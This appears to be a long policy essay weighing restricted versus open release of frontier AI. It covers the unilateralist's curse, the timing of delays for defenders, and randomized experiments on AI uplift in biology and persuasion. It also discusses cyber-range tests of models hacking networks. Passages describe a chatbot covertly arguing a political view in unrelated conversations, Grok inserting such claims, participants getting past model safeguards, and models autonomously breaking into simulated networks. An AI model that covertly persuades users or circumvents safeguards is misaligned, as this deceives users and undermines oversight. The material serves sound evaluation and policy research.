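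Unlike the five in the example, real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their mistakes are likely to coincide. If they always reached the same judgement, the chance of a wrongful release would be 20% instead of 67%. But companies make money from releases, and each may reason that a rival will soon release a similar model anyway. Both make each company more willing to release, which raises the chance that at least one will wrongly do so.

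Bostrom and colleagues give historical examples of people acting alone. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and none had revealed it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy prevented public scrutiny of nuclear policy.

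Developers could weaken the curse by sharing their evidence before deciding. Each could also require a larger expected benefit before acting, because a developer who finds that they alone favour release has reason to suspect they are mistaken. If neither is enough, they could leave the decision to a vote or a common institution. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when a large group of American researchers paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

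Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act may exclude people who could have acquired the ability but decided that doing so was a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI developers would exclude anyone who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build. It would also give no vote to the people whom a release would affect.

Without coordination, the unilateralist's curse leads to too many bad releases, but it also applies to vetoes. If a beneficial model needs approval from five bodies, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 67% chance that at least one blocks it. Controlled development that gave every participant a veto would therefore block too many good releases.

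Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may count against their advice. Many advances came from people who defied most of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, cites this admission and defends unilateral action.

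Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They add that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a tendency to act alone brought them closer to the right balance. Neither answer shows that today's AI developers are too willing to act alone. But a history of mostly beneficial rebels is weak evidence about a release that could cause a catastrophe, because one bad enough outcome could outweigh many good ones.

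### How much time a delay gives defenders

Even if every leading developer held back, others would eventually be able to build an equivalent model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes that the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

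This makes a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, much harder to control than the most advanced AI. A government can find out who is training the most advanced systems by watching a small number of very large computing centres, but to keep the fixed capability from spreading, it would have to watch more and more ordinary machines. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it.

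Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which society knows what malicious people will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes a similar "defender's window" in computer security, a period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last.

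The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders work and how soon the capability spreads. Suppose defenders need D months to prepare, starting when the capability first appears in a frontier model. If the developer delays general release by S months and the diffusion lag is L months, attackers get the capability after min(S, L) months, the shorter of the two. The period of exposure is then D - min(S, L) months, or zero if that is negative.

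The table shows the months of exposure when the diffusion lag is six months:

| Delay before general release | Defenders need 10 months | Defenders need 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 |
| 4 months | 6 | 3 |
| 6 months | 4 | 1 |
| 12 months | 4 | 1 |

Each month of delay removes a month of exposure until the delay matches the diffusion lag. After that, further delay only keeps the model from legitimate customers, because attackers can already get the capability elsewhere. Faster preparation reduces exposure whatever the release date.

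Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to slow the spread of a capability for a limited time, for instance by keeping new frontier models private at first. The other is to predict dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders can start sooner. Suppose defenders need ten months to prepare, and the capability spreads six months after it first appears. Three months' warning before it appears would reduce the period of exposure from four months to one.

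But early warnings can be wrong. Toner believed that AI able to help novices create known pathogens was clearly in sight, but the novices with AI in the Active Site trial did no better than those without it. Defences such as disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment would still be useful if the warning came too early, because they also protect against natural outbreaks.

In practice, AI capabilities may spread quickly. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes in *The Defender's Window* that in 2026 the company began reserving its cyber capabilities for trusted defenders, and that other companies have since released open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier in these capabilities. If he is right, withholding a cyber capability for a year would give defenders little more time than withholding it for those few months.

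An early general release may shorten the lag L as well as S, because it gives competitors more outputs to use for distillation.

The time defenders need, D, varies widely. Brockman asked an OpenAI model to check his personal website. It found 13 security issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in roughly another hour. A large organisation has far more to check. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security effort that involved more than 250 people and covered over 100 service areas. Staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, but finding possible flaws was only part of the work. The AI agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates and could reproduce only 19.5% on running software. Follow-up checks found that some fixes had been added to the code but had not reached all the machines that needed them.

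OpenAI had its own code, its own frontier models and hundreds of staff. A small hospital or water company might need much longer, and attackers can target the slowest organisation. Basing D on the time the best-prepared defenders need would be a mistake, because the exposure would appear to end while many organisations were still vulnerable.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in persuading organisations to buy AI security tools quickly. Its chart of the defender's window shows a gap between what defenders can do and what widely available models can do, but OpenAI's *Defense Factory* makes clear that the curves are illustrations, not measurements or forecasts.

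### Secrecy, open code and abuse

Controlled development requires some secrecy, which can keep out malicious outsiders but can also help malicious insiders. Pistono and Yampolskiy argue that closed, proprietary software would be ideal for a group building a malevolent AI, because trade secrets, copyright and claims of national security could protect it from inspection. They also point out that intelligence agencies have tampered with closed software and hardware, sometimes without the manufacturer's knowledge.

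Critics of controlled development rely on Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if its enemies know how it works. If a system is safe only while nobody understands it, a single leak can defeat it. Open code also lets many people look for flaws, and Pistono and Yampolskiy note that more people have historically tried to fix software than to damage it.

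But the same authors recognise that published AI code could let people with little technical skill turn a safe system into a malevolent one, and they see no clear way to prevent this. Open code lets more people find and repair flaws, but terrorists and criminals sometimes find them first.

The comparison with open-source software is weaker for modern AI than it was when the paper was written in 2016. Programmers can read source code and see what it instructs a computer to do. A model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and people cannot read a hidden loyalty or a dangerous skill in them in the same way. Publishing the weights lets outsiders run many more experiments on the model, which is valuable, but it does not make the model transparent. Defenders can also protect themselves from a flaw in ordinary software by installing the corrected version, but correcting a model does not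 stop an attacker from using an old version as a weapon.

A developer could address the worry about abuse by giving independent inspectors access to a closed model. The inspectors would need to see the training process and internal uses as well as the finished product, and be free to publish serious problems. If the developer chose the inspectors and could suppress their findings, insiders could still hide abuse.

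### Control and the concentration of power

Restricting access to a powerful AI gives more power to the people who still have it. Ten people who each had a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of abusing an AI catastrophically would together create a risk of about 1% a year, the same as 100,000 ordinary users who each had a 1-in-10-million chance. Restricting access therefore reduces total risk only if the people in control are sufficiently trustworthy or if others can stop them. The coup scenarios described earlier are the extreme case of abuse by those in control. Proposals to bring all frontier development into a single secured facility would make it more important that these people can be trusted or stopped.

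In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) expects superhuman AI to spread the ability to build weapons of mass destruction, and also to shift much of society's economic and social activity into systems run by a few giant companies. Secure laboratories would not solve the second of these dangers, since the companies would own the AI inside them. Aguirre wants governments to prevent anyone from building AGI and to encourage the development of powerful but more limited tools instead.

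Aguirre's plan includes legal limits on the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the limits through those companies. He would also make developers of the most dangerous systems strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The limits on computing power would apply to the people in charge as well as the public. But someone would have to enforce them, and Aguirre expects that lasting control would need international agreements. As the computing power needed for a given capability falls, governments would also have to tighten the limits or accept that the capability will spread.

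Toner reaches the opposite conclusion about long-term restrictions on misuse. She expects any serious attempt to permanently prevent the spread of dangerous AI to become more invasive and less effective over time, because the number of machines to monitor keeps growing. She does not object to short delays, or to chip controls that limit how many organisations can train frontier models.

A temporary restriction may be hard to end. An agency or company with exclusive access has an incentive to find reasons to keep it, and outsiders who have not seen the model will struggle to argue that it is safe. Based on the exposure formula, one possible limit is the point at which a comparable capability becomes widely available elsewhere, which outsiders can check. After that point, withholding the original no longer protects anyone from misuse, so the developer needs a different justification to continue.

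Bostrom's reason for preparing stronger controls in advance is that a surveillance system or an international agreement takes years to establish, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He considers building the surveillance system early and leaving it mostly unused, but accepts that even a dormant system could make oppression more likely. The dangerous discovery may never come, but the system would exist from the start, and any later government could use it.

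### Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers

Critics of restriction often argue that AI will help defenders more, at least in computer security. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, notes that defenders far outnumber attackers, have much more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can use AI to check code before releasing it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain, because a skilled team of attackers can already break into any organisation it chooses. Better tools would therefore help such a team less than they would help defenders, who are currently losing.

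Saxe points out that AI able to deceive people has been available for several years without transforming how attackers work. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about AI that finds and exploits software flaws by itself, because that AI is newer and replaces a scarcer skill than writing a convincing email.

Saxe concludes that companies should make frontier cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding quickly. He argues that serious attackers would tend to avoid a monitored service and could use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, so restricting access would mostly affect defenders. He also wants American companies to release more open-weight models.

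His argument shows that a restriction can slow defenders down, which the exposure formula leaves out. Suppose defenders need ten months to prepare with full access to a model, and a restriction creates a six-month diffusion lag. If the developer gives them everything they need during the lag, exposure lasts four months. If so many defenders lack access that they need 18 months, exposure lasts 12 months, compared with ten after an immediate release. The restriction reduces exposure only if it adds less than six months to the time defenders need.

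Brockman shares much of Saxe's optimism. He expects AI to write far more secure code and to prove mathematically that some software is secure, which was previously impractical. But he defends OpenAI's decision to give its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders first. The two positions differ mainly over the period before old software is repaired and over how many defenders a vetting programme can reach.

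Companies have also disagreed about this. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, from April 2026, contrasts OpenAI's plan to expand defenders' access with Anthropic's tighter restrictions. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told the outlet that attackers did not need the most advanced models to cause real harm. If she is right, withholding the best model prevents only the risk it adds beyond that of less advanced models.

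An Estonian group that includes the head of the country's National Cyber Security Centre is less hopeful about the present. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has shifted the economics of cyberattacks in attackers' favor. Attackers used to take months to exploit a newly published flaw, but now take days or sometimes hours. Many tasks in an attack have become cheaper and easier to scale, while defenders must still keep services running, obey the law and avoid mistakes.

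Both assessments could be correct at different times. A world in which AI has checked and repaired most software might be safer than today's, but to get there, organisations have to update old systems they cannot simply switch off. The case for a delay is strongest while they are making these updates. If defenders end up with a lasting advantage, the case will weaken as the updates are completed.

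The balance between attack and defence may be quite different in biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured, and people have to agree to take it. Defenders may need years to prepare for a new biological threat, even if AI helps them design a treatment quickly. Evidence that AI favours defenders of software is a poor reason to expect the same for epidemics.

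### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

Another objection is that the capabilities will spread anyway, so governments should concentrate on reducing the damage attacks do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that AI policy has focused on changing what AI can do and needs to give more attention to how society adapts. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI rather than a replacement for them.

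In biology, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks sooner, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many viruses. In computer security, she suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as rough examples, since she is not a specialist in either field. Unlike restrictions on a particular company's model, many of these measures would work against insiders, people using a stolen model and attackers who did not use AI at all.

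Estonia has had to think about resilience since 2007, when it suffered what Raieste and colleagues call the first national-scale cyberattack. They want to ensure that no incident is decisive, rather than make the country invulnerable, partly by choosing in advance which state functions must never fail. They also advise governments to tell the public the truth quickly, because attackers often try to convince citizens that their country is broken. If an attack causes little disruption and people still trust their institutions, an enemy has less reason to attack.

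This works best when a society can recover from an attack. A power company can restore electricity after a blackout, and a bank can restore its records from a backup. But an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people before the response took effect. The worse a single attack could be, the stronger the reason to keep the capability from attackers, even if only for a short time.

Resilience also needs time and money that governments may not provide. Toner prefers it to indefinite restriction, but doubts it would be enough if AI advanced very fast and several new threats arrived within a few years. She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, say they want only a delay of a year or two while defenders prepare. That is close to her own proposal, although it sounds very different from a promise to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands permanently.

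The two positions conflict again if a capability has no adequate defence. Bostrom allows that some destructive technologies may always be easier to develop than protection against them. A temporary delay would only postpone the danger from such a technology, because defenders would never finish preparing for it. Society would then have to either live with the risk or maintain the kind of permanent control that Toner considers ineffective and a threat to freedom.

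## Controlled experiments on whether AI helps people do harm

Most scenarios and forecasts have to assume how much AI would help an attacker, but researchers can measure some of that help by experiment. They recruit volunteers and randomly assign each to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI. Everyone attempts the same task, and judges assess the results without knowing who had AI. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more skilled than the other, so a large difference in success is probably due to the AI.

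Two groups will usually differ a little even if AI has no effect. Researchers therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect. They usually call a gap statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

### Early experiments with written plans

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams at RAND plan a biological attack with or without a language model. According to a summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), the study had 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023, and the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64).

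OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. They had up to five hours to answer questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that an experiment of this size could detect only very large effects. The experts may have gained more because they asked better questions, or because only they had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse risky questions.

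Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organisations may have overstated their results. RAND had concluded that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, although its teams had only written plans.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The Active Site trial, whose results Parry and colleagues' forecasters tried to predict, tested whether AI helps people do the physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. A randomly chosen 77 had the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers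 turned off. The other 76 had the internet, but AI tools were blocked.

The participants attempted five tasks that together simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so.

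The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between, so this result does not show that AI had no effect.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With five successes in the internet group, 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

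Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). People with AI also finished this task about six days sooner on average.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is better evidence against a very large effect than for a small one, and the researchers chose the combined analysis after finding that too few people had completed the tasks. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, but the same people appear at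 every step, so a few good participants could put their group ahead at many of them.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although people with AI submitted their first orders sooner, they were no more likely to order the right things. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

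The trial left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. The results therefore do not show whether AI would help someone obtain equipment or organise the work.

AI appeared to help more in a smaller laboratory experiment. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time.

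After a second attempt, the Los Alamos researchers reported four successes with AI and three without. But when they describe the attempts, they give only two successes without AI, one in each round. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the AI's effect. The pilot is more useful as a guide to designing such experiments than as an estimate of uplift.

### Computer-based biology tasks

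AI made a much larger difference in the experiment reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Biology novices worked on problems from eight sets of tests, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people from non-science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding and longer problems, usually one each.

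The main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the scores. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold, from about 5% to just over 17%.

Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. On questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 10% without AI and 41% with it, while experts scored 31%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

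The models often scored higher alone than the people using them did. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25%, while models alone scored 49%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people sometimes failed to rely on a model even when it was right. If so, a user who handed over the whole problem might gain more than these participants did. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, where novices with AI beat the best model by 28% to 21%, though a few participants had found some of the questions online.

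AI gave no clear benefit on one long virology problem, where people scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving every participant the main scientific paper needed for the problem removed the advantage of using AI to search the literature. However, they also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' safeguards hardly hindered users, because 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than participants saying the safeguards were easy to defeat, since some may have met refusals without mentioning them and others may never have asked for anything a safeguard would block. The sample was also small, with ten people answering most of the written questions, so their particular habits could have influenced the result.

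### Attack plans graded by specialists

Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested whether an unreleased model helped people plan attacks rather than answer individual questions. The 527 participants, who generally had some relevant education but were not specialists, wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some planned from scratch with the model, others used a search engine, and one group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

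An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model to resist such requests and updated its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

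These criteria make false alarms less likely but can miss smaller gains. For example, the model seemed to help people revise the practical side of their chemical plans, but this did not count because there was no matching gain when they planned from scratch. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so the improvement may have come from having more time rather than from the model.

The experiment also shows why researchers need a comparison group. Specialists rated the model's instruction as at least expert level in 69% of chemical cases and 19% of biological cases, but the model provided no material uplift for either kind of plan. Expert-level advice may add little if people can find much of the same information with a search engine.

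AI developers can also measure marginal risk instead of uplift by comparing a new model with one that is already public. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a trial, conducted before the release of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have already reconstructed. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model.

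The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of ten people with Beam and eight of ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1.

The trial cannot support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift, because no participants worked with only the internet. It is some evidence that Beam adds little to the risk from Kimi K3, but ten people are too few to rule out rare successes. Even if one in four Beam users could produce a high-scoring plan, a group of ten would still have about a 6% chance of producing none.

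The trial also does not show why Beam's users scored so low. In Reflection's other tests, Beam showed about as much knowledge of laboratory work with human pathogens as Kimi K3 but refused dangerous requests far more often. Refusals may therefore explain part of the gap between the two groups, and retraining could remove those refusals.

### Why the results differ

The laboratory trial found no significant benefit, while novices working on a computer made large gains. The age of the models does not explain the difference, because the two experiments used many of the same ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Safeguards do not explain it either, because Hong and colleagues turned off the safety classifiers for the laboratory trial, yet Zhang and colleagues' participants gained more using models with safeguards.

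The difference between answering questions and doing physical work is a more likely explanation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues' exploratory analysis found no sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped, but almost all their participants were beginners.

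The detailed results of the laboratory trial do not fully fit this explanation. AI showed the clearest sign of benefit in growing cells, which is manual work. It helped less with assembling DNA, where participants needed the models to analyse genetic sequences. The models' mistakes were therefore part of the obstacle, and newer models may make fewer. Hong and colleagues mention that biology-specific systems introduced since the trial make far fewer errors in this kind of analysis.

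Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments can create a false sense of security when they treat tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words, as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work, but not how often amateurs succeed, and making an explosive is different from making a virus. The laboratory trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, a task the trial's researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

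The two experiments also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, while Hong and colleagues' main measure required success at all three core tasks. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each of three independent tasks from 40% to 50%. The chance of completing all three then rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. With 77 participants in each group, about five would succeed without AI and ten with it, too small a difference to be statistically significant.

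Statistical significance can be the wrong standard for deciding whether to release a model. The usual test limits the risk of reporting an effect that does not exist, but a developer may do more harm by missing one that does. It would help to set in advance how much uplift is unacceptable and then check whether the data can rule it out. The laboratory trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models raised novices' success on a typical task by a factor of more than about 2.6, though a doubling remains possible.

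That upper limit also applies only to the models and people in the trial. By December 2026, those models were more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. More skilled users might have got more help. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

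### Persuasion in a single conversation

Persuasion is easier to study than biology because researchers can safely test real persuasion on thousands of people. It matters for propaganda and fraud, which both depend on changing what people believe or do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking to an AI or a person. A control group had a neutral chat, to show how much opinions would change without persuasion.

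The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and studying its methods, they did not improve significantly.

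Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, which a propagandist would have no reason to do, it did no better than the coached debaters.

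Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims appeared to work about as well as true ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Someone spreading disinformation could therefore benefit from the AI's speed without keeping its claims accurate.

AI could also change what people did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Fundraisers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Giving a few pence to a well-known charity is very different from sending savings to a stranger, so this result does not mean that AI would be three times as good at fraud.

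Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. Fading matters less in fraud, because the victim has to stay convinced only until the money arrives.

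### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to persuade them. A company secretly trying to influence its users would have to do so while they asked about other things. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, and people noticed.

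Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler form of persuasion. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

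Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval -1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open one.

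One reason is that people rarely received the covert message. After five weeks, only a third of participants with the covert chatbot had seen a mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to prompt relevant conversations, but 40% of this group still never saw one.

The message also had little effect on the people who received it. Adjusting for those who never received it roughly doubled the estimated effect, but this was still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. Passing remarks may be weaker than a sustained argument, as covert conversations had a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

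The gap between one point and 21 probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but much of the covert message had reached people days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was nearly three times the overall figure, though still less than a third of the open conversation's. If the 21-point shift faded as quickly as the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, only about three points would remain after several months.

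Covert persuasion might also work better than it did in this experiment. Velez and colleagues only changed the chatbot's instructions and told it to be restrained, whereas a developer could train a model to be more persuasive. Even a one-point shift could decide a close election. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it, and they expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue.

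Although the covert chatbot was restrained, people given it were slightly more likely than others to call their chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot more forceful would run a greater risk of losing users and being found out.

These experiments suggest that outsiders and insiders pose different dangers. A fraudster or propagandist who can get people into a long conversation is in a position more like the AI's in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A company with a hidden political aim already has millions of users but few natural chances to argue with them. Velez and colleagues note that independent auditors could look for hidden persuasion by giving a chatbot the same prompts over time and checking whether its answers become more political.

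## Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards

Because experiments with volunteers can take months, developers and government institutes also test models directly. Some tests measure what a model can do with its safeguards switched off, which matters most if someone steals the weights or an insider misuses the model. Others measure what a malicious customer can get from the model with its safeguards on.

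Test results with and without safeguards can be very different. Suppose one model can complete a harmful task 90% of the time, but its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. A malicious customer would then succeed about 0.9% of the time. If a weaker model can complete the task only 20% of the time, but its safeguards stop half of the attempts, the customer would succeed 10% of the time. The weaker model would therefore be more dangerous to offer to the public, although the stronger one would be more dangerous if someone stole it and removed its safeguards.

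### Attacks on simulated networks

Outsiders usually need the developer's help to test a closed model without its safeguards. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government early versions of their models, in some cases with safeguards reduced or removed (Tech Newsday, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have similar agreements. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which runs the tests, had already completed more than 40 assessments.

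The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the country's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest of them, Zero Energy, as a company network whose design went through a security review. The designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to find an unintended one.

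OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cyber test in every run they completed, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts without human help, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. In response, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

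Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are weak evidence of how many other networks the model could enter. Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain why the newer models did so much better.

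The low cost matters even if the model would do much worse against real companies. If it broke into only one real network in a hundred and each attempt cost $50, an attacker would spend about $5,000 on computing per successful break-in.

Progress has also been faster than the AI Security Institute expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The institute reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster one.

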